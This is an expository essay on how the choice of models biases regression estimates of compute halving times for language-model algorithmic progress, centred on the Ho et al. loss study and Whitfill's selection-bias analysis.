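# How the choice of models biases regression estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

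## What a compute halving time measures

Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, or compute, and the amount needed for a given level of performance has fallen for years as developers found better model designs, training procedures and data. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the data. They usually express it as a compute halving time, which is how long it takes for the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance to fall by half, or as an annual factor. At 3× per year, a developer needs a third of the compute that the same result took a year earlier.

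Researchers estimate the rate by fitting a statistical relationship to the training compute, performance and release dates of models that others have released. Their estimates vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the halving time at about 8 months, while some later work on newer models finds progress of 16× to 60× per year, which is a halving time of two to three months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI models, found that the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× per year. Some of this spread comes from small samples, and some from the choice of models. The samples include both small models trained with little compute and huge ones that set new records, and the estimate depends on the mix.

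### Compute and performance

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Many developers don't publish these figures, so a good share of the compute numbers in any sample are outsiders' estimates.

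Performance is measured in two main ways, the older of which is loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20, or a loss of about 3.0, means that the model predicts as well on average as if it had narrowed the next token to 20 equally likely options. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

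The other form is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. Scores are closer to what users care about, but they cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat while the questions are too hard, then steep, then flat again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale with no ceiling. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

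All the estimates depend on performance rising fairly smoothly with compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this pattern as holding across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is an empirical regularity and could break down. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by ten adds about the same amount of capability whether the starting point is 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP.

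### From two slopes to a halving time

The simplest regression that uses this pattern is

performance = a + b × ln(compute) + g × date

Here a is a constant, and b, the compute slope, is the rise in performance when ln(compute) increases by one at a fixed date. The coefficient g is the yearly rise in performance at fixed compute.

Now hold performance fixed and let a year pass. The date term adds g, so the compute term has to fall by g, which means that ln(compute) falls by g/b. The compute needed has then shrunk by a factor of m = exp(g/b), and the halving time in months is

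12 × ln 2 / ln m = 12 × ln 2 × b/g

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, for instance, Ho and colleagues have a compute slope of 0.168 and a yearly rise of 0.297. The ratio is 1.77, so m is about 6 and the halving time a little under five months. (They took the slope from separate families of models instead of from one big regression, but the last step is the same.)

| Annual factor | Halving time | Compute needed after two years |
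|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 1/4 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1/9 |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 1/36 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1/100 |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1/3,600 |

This calculation is vulnerable to errors in b, because b is the denominator of g/b, which appears in an exponent. If g stays the same and the estimate of b halves, the annual factor squares, so 3× becomes 9×.

In practice g does not stay put, which makes matters worse. Compute and release date rise together, because developers train larger models every year, and the regression has to split one upward trend between the two. Call the total yearly rise in performance S and the yearly growth of ln(compute) c. In a least-squares fit, S = g + b × c exactly, so

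g/b = S/b − c

An estimate of b that is too low therefore both raises g and shrinks the denominator. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, and the compute of the largest training runs grew about 5× a year, so c is about 1.6. With these rough figures, the formula gives 3× per year and a halving time of 7.3 months for a slope of 0.20, but 20× and 2.8 months for a slope of 0.12. Ho and colleagues found a similar spread across three generations of Meta's Llama models, where slopes of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12 gave annual factors of 4×, 5× and 20×.

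The gap is much larger in the older work on loss. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compares estimates of the exponent on training data, which corresponds to b. The exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the regression on released models. Taken at face value, this means the regression overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, and correcting it would lengthen a halving time of 8 months to six years. Whitfill treats this as a first-pass figure, since the experiments and the regression could differ for many other reasons.

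### Catch-up gains and frontier gains

Even if we knew g/b exactly, it would be unclear what kind of progress it describes. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is the first to score 50 on some benchmark, and a year later another developer reaches 50 with 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a tenfold catch-up gain, meaning a tenfold drop in the compute needed to reach a level that some model had already reached. Catch-up gains are easy to observe, given decent compute figures.

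A fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability level does not show how much more capable a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can now be. A developer that matches an earlier model with less compute may have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach the existing level without making a higher level reachable at 10²⁵ FLOP. A new method may also save a lot of compute at one scale and little at another.

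The measured gain can also be larger because the first model wasted compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the breakthrough image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. But AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, even with no change in later methods.

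The frontier gain, by contrast, is the part of the rise in the best available performance that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Researchers often express it through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. If today's methods are ten times as efficient as the reference method, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain, and got a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute.

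Checking such a number would require running the comparison that defines it. Hernandez and Brown define that comparison as "scaling up" the 2012 models until they match those of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody did this. They had first thought of asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge compute budget, but gave that up as unobservable. Language models present the same problem, because no collection of released models includes one that used GPT-4's methods with ten times GPT-4's compute. Researchers can train small models with an old method and extrapolate, but the answer then depends on the extrapolation.

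The catch-up gain can also understate progress. A record-setting model may contain a large improvement in methods that the gain can't measure, because no earlier model reached the same level. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up DQN, an older game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. They therefore thought their 44-fold figure might seriously underestimate progress in image classification.

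The regression has only one date coefficient to cover both quantities. It assumes that a year of progress cuts the compute for any given score by a factor of m, and that the same year makes any given amount of compute worth m times as much. Both hold if all models released at one time use equally good methods, and if those methods help equally at every scale. Real samples break the first condition routinely. An invented sample of four models is enough to see what happens then:

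| Model | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Year 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 |
| Large, sets the record | Year 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 |
| Small, efficient | Year 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 |
| Very large, sets the record | Year 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 |

In year 0, ten times the compute raises the score by 10 points. The old methods would therefore have scored 60 with 10²⁶ FLOP, the same score as the new record-holder. The whole rise from 50 to 60 came from compute, so the frontier gain is zero. The catch-up gain is still tenfold.

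A least-squares fit to all four models gives 6 points per tenfold increase in compute and 7 points per year. The annual factor is therefore 10 to the power 7/6, or about 15×, which is a halving time of 3.1 months. This is higher than the catch-up gain and far from the frontier gain. The same regression shows no progress if the small efficient model is left out, and an annual factor of 10× if the very large one is left out instead. The estimate from all four models is 15× because the better methods went into the small model, so in year 1 two models that differ a hundredfold in compute are only 10 points apart. This flattens the fitted compute slope, which makes measured progress faster.

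In a sample of a couple of hundred models, no single model affects the estimate this much. But a real sample also includes many models that were neither compute-efficient for their level of performance nor the best of their time, and the regression averages over them too. Its date coefficient measures how much the average model in the sample improved over time at a given amount of compute. That average can change because methods improved or because different developers started releasing models.

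### Who uses the figures

People use these estimates to answer questions that call for different kinds of gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a range of 2× to 6× per year, with 3× as the main figure, and lists it beside the 5× yearly growth in training compute as a driver of frontier capability, so it uses the estimate as a gain at the frontier. The report also makes a conversion error. According to the report, progress at the upper bound of current estimates would cut compute needs by 10 to 100 times by 2030, but 6× per year for four years is a factor of about 1,300. A cut of 10 to 100 times over four years corresponds to roughly 2× to 3× per year, which is the lower half of the range.

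Work on regulation mostly needs the catch-up gain, because a regulator wants to know how soon a known capability can be reached on a smaller budget, including through distillation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at 3× per year, a training run that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At 60× per year, it would need about three. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60× per year. It argues that legal thresholds on training compute would have to keep falling, and would stop being workable once a dangerous model fits on hardware nobody monitors. The argument holds at either end of the range, but governments would have almost four times as long at 3× as at 60×.

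The estimate matters most in work on a software-driven intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in compute or human staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this using the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. It calculates the rate as a weighted average. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 3.2× per year from the prices of using open models. The other half is split evenly among three estimates of progress in training efficiency, which stand in for missing data: 2.7× from the regression on language model loss, 2.5× from image classification, and 1.1× from experiments with older model designs, counting only the gains that do not depend on scale. The weighted geometric mean is about 2.5× per year, a halving time of 9.0 months.

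In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires, among other things, that efficiency grow faster than research staff, or about 2.4× per year. This is equivalent to a halving time of 9.7 months, and the central estimate is three weeks shorter. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs. It occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

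## The 2012–2023 loss regression and its sample

The halving time of about 8 months comes from a regression that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 to language models from 2012 to 2023. Later critics mostly start from this study. The paper first came out in March 2024, and a revised version with corrected data and different numbers appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

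### From parameters and data to compute

The regression has no single term for compute. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind derived from training experiments in 2022 and which splits a model's loss L into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data in tokens. E is the loss that remains with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The A term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the B term is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents set how quickly the extra loss shrinks as N and D grow. For instance, with β = 0.04, ten times the data cuts the B term by about 9%.

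To this Ho and colleagues add progress. They assume that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N by one constant factor and D by another. After t years, a model with N parameters performs like an older one with N × exp(pt) parameters, and its data are worth D × exp(qt) tokens. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−αp × t) + (B/D^β) × exp(−βq × t)

Fitting this to released models yields the exponents α and β and the yearly terms αp and βq. Dividing each yearly term by its exponent gives p and q, the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at rate p + q, and the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / (p + q).

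In the first version, the parameter exponent is 0.068 and its yearly term is 0.004, so p is about 0.06. The data exponent is 0.040 and its yearly term is 0.036, so q is 0.90. Gains in parameter efficiency alone would halve the compute needed in almost 12 years, and gains in data efficiency alone would halve it in a little over 9 months. Together they halve it in 8.7 months. The published figure is slightly different, at 8.4 months, because it is a median over many refits. So nearly all the measured progress consists of needing less data. The regression cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

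Adding p and q could be misleading when progress is this lopsided. As a check, Ho and colleagues calculated how far the loss falls when compute doubles and the developer splits it optimally between parameters and data, and then how long algorithmic progress takes to produce the same fall. They got 8.6 months, so adding p and q introduces little error.

A bigger simplification is the assumption that efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill points out that, taken literally, this means Anthropic can't have better algorithms than xAI in the same year, nor xAI better ones than academic researchers. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since written in an essay for Epoch AI that the assumption is "clearly false".

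### Which models are in the sample

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For each model, they needed the parameter count, the dataset size, the publication date and a perplexity on at least one of three benchmarks. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 share a test set of Wikipedia articles, while the older Penn Treebank consists of newspaper text. About 231 models had all the required data. To stop a few papers from dominating the sample, they kept at most three models per paper. The paper on Meta's OPT models would otherwise have contributed 14.

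The sample has 103 transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and 127 other models. Most of the others are older recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Ho and colleagues give a figure of 10²⁵ for the largest training runs at the time they wrote.

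The sample has few models from before 2017 and few of the large runs that set records in the 2020s. Only about one in ten models with known compute lies above 10²² FLOP, and the regression cannot include a model whose developer doesn't publish its size. Models that use old methods at large scale are the scarcest, since no one trained an LSTM with as much compute as GPT-3. They would be the most useful for the regression because they would show the effect of adding compute while methods stay the same. Without them, the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the paper extrapolates for 2014 to 2023 also can't be observed directly in the data.

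Ho and colleagues deliberately left out distilled models and models that use compression, automated architecture search or text retrieval, because they expected these to scale differently. Distilled models tend to be recent, small and good for their size, so leaving them out probably lowers the measured rate of progress.

When a paper presented ten or more models, Ho and colleagues prioritized those with the lowest perplexity in their category and dropped minor variants. This is reasonable for tracking the best methods, but it selects models on the outcome that the regression is meant to explain. If this selection is equally strong in every year, it only shifts the constants A and B. But if later papers tried more variants before reporting the best one, their models would look unusually good for their date, and some of that advantage would be mistaken for progress.

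### The published estimates

| Estimate | First version, 95% interval | NeurIPS version, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred form of the equation | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Pooled over several forms | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

The abstract of the NeurIPS version still gives "approximately every 8 months", now with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. These figures come from the pooled estimate, so "2 to 22" is not a wider interval around the earlier 8.4-month estimate. The preferred equation now gives 6.1 months, or 3.9× per year, compared with 2.7× for 8.4 months. Its 95% interval went from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8 months.

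Ho and colleagues say the results changed because they rechecked the data, fixing the errors they found, and changed the pooling. The first version pooled the ten best-predicting combinations of an equation and a regularisation strength (the size of the penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero), so the same equation could count several times. The revised version uses each equation once, at its best strength, which better represents the disagreement between equations.

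The pooling doesn't affect the preferred equation, so the drop from 8.4 to 6.1 months seems to come from the corrected data. Ho and colleagues correctly note that the drop is well within their original uncertainty, but it is still large for a second analysis of the same collection of papers.

Whitfill found the error in the code, which according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI "didn't change the numbers very much". The essay attributes the wider interval to the updated data instead.

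### How weakly the data separate compute from date

Ho and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the equation to many random resamples of the dataset. In the first version, the interval for the yearly parameter term is −0.058 to 0.032, and the interval for the yearly data term is −0.002 to 0.080. Both include zero, so neither term is statistically significant on its own. In the NeurIPS version, the 90% interval for the data term is 0.017 to 0.082, which excludes zero. Ho and colleagues still describe both terms as insignificant at the 5% level, which is a stricter test than whether a 90% interval excludes zero.

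When one of the two yearly terms is high in a refit, the other tends to be low. This would be expected if later models had both more parameters and more data, because improvement over time in one term could then stand in for improvement in the other. Their sum is steadier, and it is positive in about 95% of 1,000 refits. Ho reports in the Epoch AI essay that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the result for compute was much more stable.

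An estimate can be stable without being well identified, because the regression still has to separate the effect of compute from the effect of date. Epoch AI lists this among the limitations in its summary of the study.

In a rough calculation, changing the compute slope b by a fifth in either direction moves the halving time across nearly the whole 95% interval. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute about every six months, so ln(compute) rises by about 1.39 a year, which is c in the simple formula g/b = S/b − c. A halving time of 8.4 months means a g/b of 0.99. If S and c stay fixed, lowering b by a fifth gives a halving time of 5.3 months, and raising it by a fifth gives 14 months. The exact figures could differ, because average training compute in the sample may not have grown as fast as compute for the largest runs.

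Ho and colleagues also tried an equation with a single compute term, which is close to the simplest regression on compute and date. It gives a halving time of only 1 to 5 months. Its compute exponent is 0.004, so ten times the compute would lower the reducible part of the loss by less than 1%. Their preferred equation implies an exponent of about 0.05, or a reduction of about 11%.

They have good reason to reject the compute-only equation, which treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as equal to a model with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. Nobody trains models like the first one, but the ratio of parameters to data in the sample varies over five orders of magnitude, so an equation that ignores this ratio is likely to give wrong results.

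The paper's other argument against the equation was that it predicts very badly. In the first version of the paper, its error on held-out models was 0.72, compared with about 0.05 for the preferred equation. In the NeurIPS version, its error is only 0.055, compared with about 0.047 for the preferred equation, but the text still describes it as far worse than every other form. It now predicts better than the forms that include no progress over time. The case against a halving time of 1 to 5 months therefore depends much more on evidence about scaling from elsewhere than on how well the equation fits these models.

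The study's other main finding is that 60–95% of the performance gains came from more compute and data, and only 5–40% from algorithms. This finding depends on the same separation of algorithmic gains from gains due to scale, and is no more reliable.

### Checks on the sample

One check let the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year, from 2016 to 2020. Progress is much faster after the break when it is set at the start of 2017, but usually only slightly faster when it is set at any other year. I would not read much into the 2017 result, because a real acceleration should not depend so much on moving the break by a year, and the early estimates come from few models.

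Ho and colleagues also find no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and say they have too little data to rule out a modest one.

They also refitted the equation without the transformers. In the first version this gives 8.8 months, close to the main estimate of 8.4, but with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed rose over time, and −30.6 months corresponds to a rise of about 1.3× a year. The 127 models are thus compatible with no progress, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak support for the main one. The NeurIPS version gives only a 90% interval for this check, −11.7 to 8.0 months.

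Keeping all the models and giving transformers their own factor works better. The factor implies that switching to a transformer gives the same benefit as increasing compute by 7.2× in the first version (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×) and 9.6× in the NeurIPS version (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×). This increase is called the compute-equivalent gain. The published coefficients imply faster remaining progress once this gain is accounted for separately, although it should look slower. By the formula above, the halving time falls from 8.7 months to about 5.7 in the first version and from 6.6 to 3.4 in the NeurIPS version when the transformer factor is added. This is mainly because the data exponent, which is in the formula's denominator, falls from 0.040 to 0.029 in the first version and from 0.030 to 0.018 in the NeurIPS version. These figures are very uncertain, but they show how easily the slope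 changes when the equation does.

The definition of training data matters too. The preferred equation sets D to the size of the dataset, whereas training compute depends on the number of tokens the model processes. The two differ when a developer goes through the data more than once, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. For those models, 6ND with the dataset size understates the compute by the same factor. Ho and colleagues therefore tried counting every token processed. Many papers don't report the number of passes, so they either dropped those models, about 90 to 100 of them, or assumed a single pass:

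| Treatment of models with unknown passes | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 3.5 months (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 months (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Kept, assuming one pass | 9.1 months (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 months (−7.3 to 20.2) |

All four intervals are 95% intervals. Ho and colleagues reasonably distrust this definition because repeated passes over the data bring diminishing returns. Still, keeping the models whose number of passes is unknown lengthens the halving time in one version of the data and shortens it in the other.

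Other checks changed the estimate less. One included every model from each paper and estimated how strongly models from the same paper resemble each other. It gave 8.1 months in the first version and 4.5 in the NeurIPS version. Another used only the models trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, about 85% of the total, and gave 5.7 months in the NeurIPS version. None of these checks adds the kinds of model missing from the sample.

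### What cross-validation can show

Ho and colleagues chose their equation by leave-one-out cross-validation. They compared 15 forms of the equation, each at six regularisation strengths. They fitted each of the 90 combinations to all the language models but one, predicted the loss of the missing model, and repeated this for every model in the sample. The preferred form explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

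This is good evidence that the release date helps to predict loss, but much weaker evidence about where the progress came from. In the first version, the forms without progress over time have an error of at least 0.063, against 0.049 for the preferred form. But the forms in which only data efficiency or only parameter efficiency improves also have errors of about 0.049, and in the NeurIPS version both predict slightly better than the preferred form.

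A form that allows a different rate of progress on each benchmark predicts as well as the preferred form in the paper's first version and better in the NeurIPS version, where its error is 0.042. Ho and colleagues kept the simpler form partly because it gives a single rate, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to accuracy.

The scores may also overstate how well all the candidates predict, because when one model is held out, up to two others from the same paper stay in the fit. The errors of models from the same paper are correlated at about 0.45.

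Cross-validation cannot detect bias from the choice of models, because the held-out models come from the same sample. Suppose better methods tend to go into smaller models, as in the invented sample of four, which makes the fitted compute slope too flat. The held-out models follow the same pattern, so the flat slope predicts their losses well, and better than the true slope would. The error would show up only on models that break the pattern, such as one trained with a 2016 method and 2023 compute, and the sample has almost none.

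## When efficient models are also small models

When the better methods go into the smaller models, the estimated compute slope is too flat. This is an example of omitted-variable bias, which occurs when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with a variable it includes. For example, suppose a researcher regresses salary on years of schooling without data on ability. If more able people stay in school longer, the coefficient on schooling will include part of the effect of ability.

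The regression on compute and date omits latent algorithm quality, which is how much better or worse a model's methods and data are than the average for its release date. This omission would only add noise if quality were unrelated to compute. In an August 2025 note that works out the consequences, Whitfill expects the two to be related, because developers can run small experiments to find out how good their methods are before choosing how much compute to use.

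### How latent quality enters the estimate

Whitfill simplifies the loss regression to a single input by assuming that only the amount of data limits the model and that the irreducible loss E is zero. The algebra is the same for any single input. With compute as the input, it starts from

performance = a + b × (ln(compute) + r × date + u)

Here b is the true compute slope and r is the true yearly growth of ln(efficiency), so r = 1.0 means efficiency grows 2.7× per year. A model's latent algorithm quality, u, is measured in the same units as ln(compute). A model with u = 0.69 performs like a model of average quality from the same date with twice the compute. By definition, u averages zero and has no trend over time, since any trend would be part of r.

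The researcher can't observe u and fits performance to compute and date alone. To see what comes out, let d be the slope of u on ln(compute) among models of the same date, and let c be the yearly growth of ln(compute) in the sample. The part of u that compute and date can predict is then, apart from a constant,

d × (ln(compute) − c × date)

The date appears here because u has no trend. Average ln(compute) rises by c each year, and without the second term the average of u would rise by d × c. Putting this into the first equation gives

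performance = constant + b × (1 + d) × ln(compute) + b × (r − d × c) × date + noise

So the fitted compute slope is b × (1 + d) instead of b, and the fitted date coefficient is b × (r − d × c) instead of b × r. The estimated rate of progress is the second divided by the first:

estimated rate = (r − d × c) / (1 + d)

The regression overestimates the rate of progress when d is negative, meaning that efficient models tend to be small, and underestimates it when d is positive.

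Whitfill states this as a theorem. In a large sample, the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between latent quality and the input. Three of the theorem's four conditions are mild: the input must grow over time, more of it must improve performance, and methods must improve on average. The fourth is that d is greater than −1. If d were −1, small models would have methods good enough to match the performance of large models from the same date. The fitted compute slope would then be zero, and the rate would be undefined because calculating it requires dividing by that slope.

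The formula reproduces the 15× per year that the regression gave for the invented sample of four models. In that sample, the small model became ten times as efficient in a year and the large one did not improve, so the average gain was the square root of 10, or 3.2×. In powers of ten, r and c are both 0.5, and d is −0.4. The formula gives (0.5 + 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.17, and 10 to the power 1.17 is 15.

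Collecting more models of the same kind does not reduce the bias, because the formula gives the value that the estimate approaches as the sample grows without limit. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical validity, which is whether an estimate is reliable given a finite sample, from internal validity, which is whether it reflects a causal effect. The bootstrap intervals on published halving times address only statistical validity.

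### How large the bias can be

This example uses invented but realistic inputs. The true rate of progress is r = 1.0 (2.7× per year, or a halving time of 8.3 months), and compute grows at c = 1.4 (about 4× per year).

| d | Efficiency of a model with a tenth of the compute, same date | Estimated progress per year | Estimated halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2× as high | 30× | 2.4 months |
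| −0.3 | 2× as high | 7.6× | 4.1 months |
| −0.1 | 1.3× as high | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| 0 | The same | 2.7× | 8.3 months |
| +0.1 | 0.8× as high | 2.2× | 10.6 months |
| +0.3 | Half as high | 1.6× | 18.6 months |
| +0.5 | 0.3× as high | 1.2× | 42 months |

Above d = 0.71, the estimate of progress would be negative, even though methods improved 2.7× a year. Fast growth in compute increases the bias. With d = −0.3, the estimate would be 4.2× per year if compute had not grown, instead of 7.6×.

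The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate true progress from an estimate. The published halving time of 8.4 months corresponds to an estimated rate of 0.99, and c is again 1.39. If d was −0.3, true progress was only 1.3× per year, a halving time of 30 months. If d was +0.3, it was 5.5× per year, a halving time of 4.9 months.

A d of 0.3 in either direction requires only a moderate correlation between efficiency and compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. After adjusting for developer and release period, they found that the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Compute varied more widely, by a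 factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. If both spreads are roughly normal in logarithms, their standard deviations are about 1.4 and 2.2, and a correlation of −0.45 is enough for d = −0.3. This calculation is rough because some of the 41-fold spread is specialisation or noise in the scores, and the compute figures cover the whole period instead of a single date.

The correlation can't show up in the regression's residuals, which are the parts of performance that the regression doesn't explain. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with compute whatever the true relationship is, because the fitted slope has already absorbed any correlation.

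Whitfill also ran a simulation that kept the real dataset sizes and release dates from the loss study but replaced the losses with artificial ones. In the simulation, data efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 45% per year, about half the published rate, and the data exponent is 0.37. Latent quality is drawn at random, with a standard deviation of half the average accumulated progress in the sample. Whitfill varied the correlation between latent quality and ln(dataset size) from −1 to 1 and fitted the regression 1,000 times at each value. The regression estimates growth of 16.5% per year when the correlation is +0.5 and 93% when it is −0.5. The true halving time for the data needed to reach a given loss is 18.5 months, but these estimates imply 50 months and 9 months, respectively.

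The 93% is close to the 90% in the loss study's first version, so the published result is consistent with either no bias or half as much progress and a correlation of −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously because they depend on the assumed spread of latent quality.

### Why the correlation could go either way

Whitfill gives an argument for each sign of d. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because strong data engineering tends to come with algorithmic know-how. That would make d positive and the published rate too low. But a developer with better methods has less need for scale, which would make d negative. For example, if Anthropic can release the leading model with a modest amount of data, and xAI can't match it even with a massive amount, Anthropic has little reason to use more.

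The evidence from Mertens and colleagues is also mixed. All ten major developers in their study get more performance from a given amount of compute than the baseline group of developers, whose models are small on average. The advantage ranges from 2.3× for DeepSeek to 60.5× for Microsoft. A sample that mixes these two groups would tend to have a positive d. But within release periods, Mertens and colleagues also find a weak sign that developers of smaller models are more efficient. They attribute this to repeated experiments and fine adjustments being easier at small scale. The estimated effect is large (the compute factor is 6.6 points lower for developers whose models are ten times larger), but imprecise and not statistically significant.

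Some methods also work better at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They conclude that developers with more compute have benefited more from progress. This also makes d positive, but here the extra efficiency comes from the scale itself rather than from who chose it. The steeper fitted slope then fairly describes the effect of more compute with modern methods, although it is too steep for older ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes progress so far as largely biased toward large scales, but adds that academic labs to some extent develop methods that make better use of small training runs.

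The way models are selected for a sample can also make d negative. Suppose researchers publish or test a model only if it reaches a score of 50, and a model of average efficiency needs 10²⁵ FLOP to do so. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP then enters the sample only if it is at least ten times as efficient as the average. The small models in the sample are therefore unusually efficient for their date, while the large ones need not be. This selection effect occurs even if no developer considers its methods when choosing compute. In the extreme case where every model of a given date has the same score, d is exactly −1.

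The likely sign of d therefore depends on the sample. The loss study left out distilled models, which removed one group of efficient small models, but it also gave priority to papers' best results, which could have favoured others, so there is no good basis for assigning a sign to that sample. In newer samples with many small open models, d seems more likely to be negative, because developers put a lot of effort into making such models good for their size. Separate constants for each developer (developer fixed effects) would remove the part of latent quality that a developer's models share, but not the differences between them.

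### Testing the factor of nine

Whitfill's ninefold figure comes from the gap between the two data exponents, 0.37 in experiments and 0.04 in the regression. The experimenters kept the methods the same while varying scale, so selection could not affect their result. If selection explains the whole gap, 1 + d is 0.04/0.37, and d is about −0.89. Whitfill divides the yearly term by the larger exponent, which reduces the estimate of progress from 2.7× per year to about 1.1×. Gundlach and colleagues cite the argument as one that could reduce the estimate by about an order of magnitude.

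This division corrects only the denominator. By Whitfill's own derivation, a selection effect that lowers the exponent must also raise the yearly term, provided datasets were growing. The two simulation results fit the formula if datasets in the sample grew about 2.6× a year, which makes c about 0.95. With an estimated rate of 0.90 and d = −0.89, true progress is −0.75, meaning that the data needed for a given loss would have more than doubled every year.

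Selection can't explain the whole gap in the exponents unless methods got worse, which nobody believes. In this one-input version, true progress falls to zero at a d of about −0.49, where the true exponent is about 0.08, so selection can account for roughly a twofold gap at most. But a selection effect that halves the exponent would be enough to produce all the progress in the published estimate. The overstatement could therefore be larger than nine, though nine is a poor estimate of it.

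In the original paper, Ho and colleagues give another explanation for the low exponent. In their fit, loss falls roughly with the twentieth root of compute, an exponent of about 0.05. This is close to the 0.048 that OpenAI researchers found in 2020 and far from the values of around 0.3 in DeepMind's Chinchilla work. The two scaling laws diverge strongly below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and above 10²² FLOP, but have similar slopes in between. Ho and colleagues suggest that much of their sample lies in this middle range, where the two laws are hard to tell apart.

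The agreement with OpenAI's result matters because that result came from experiments in which developers' choices of compute played no part, so a low exponent can evidently arise without selection. The low exponent may still be wrong, since later researchers traced errors in OpenAI's scaling law to small model sizes and details of the setup. The range of compute is also an incomplete explanation. If the sample couldn't distinguish between the two laws, the interval for the data exponent should include both laws' values, but it runs from 0.023 to 0.062, which is too narrow.

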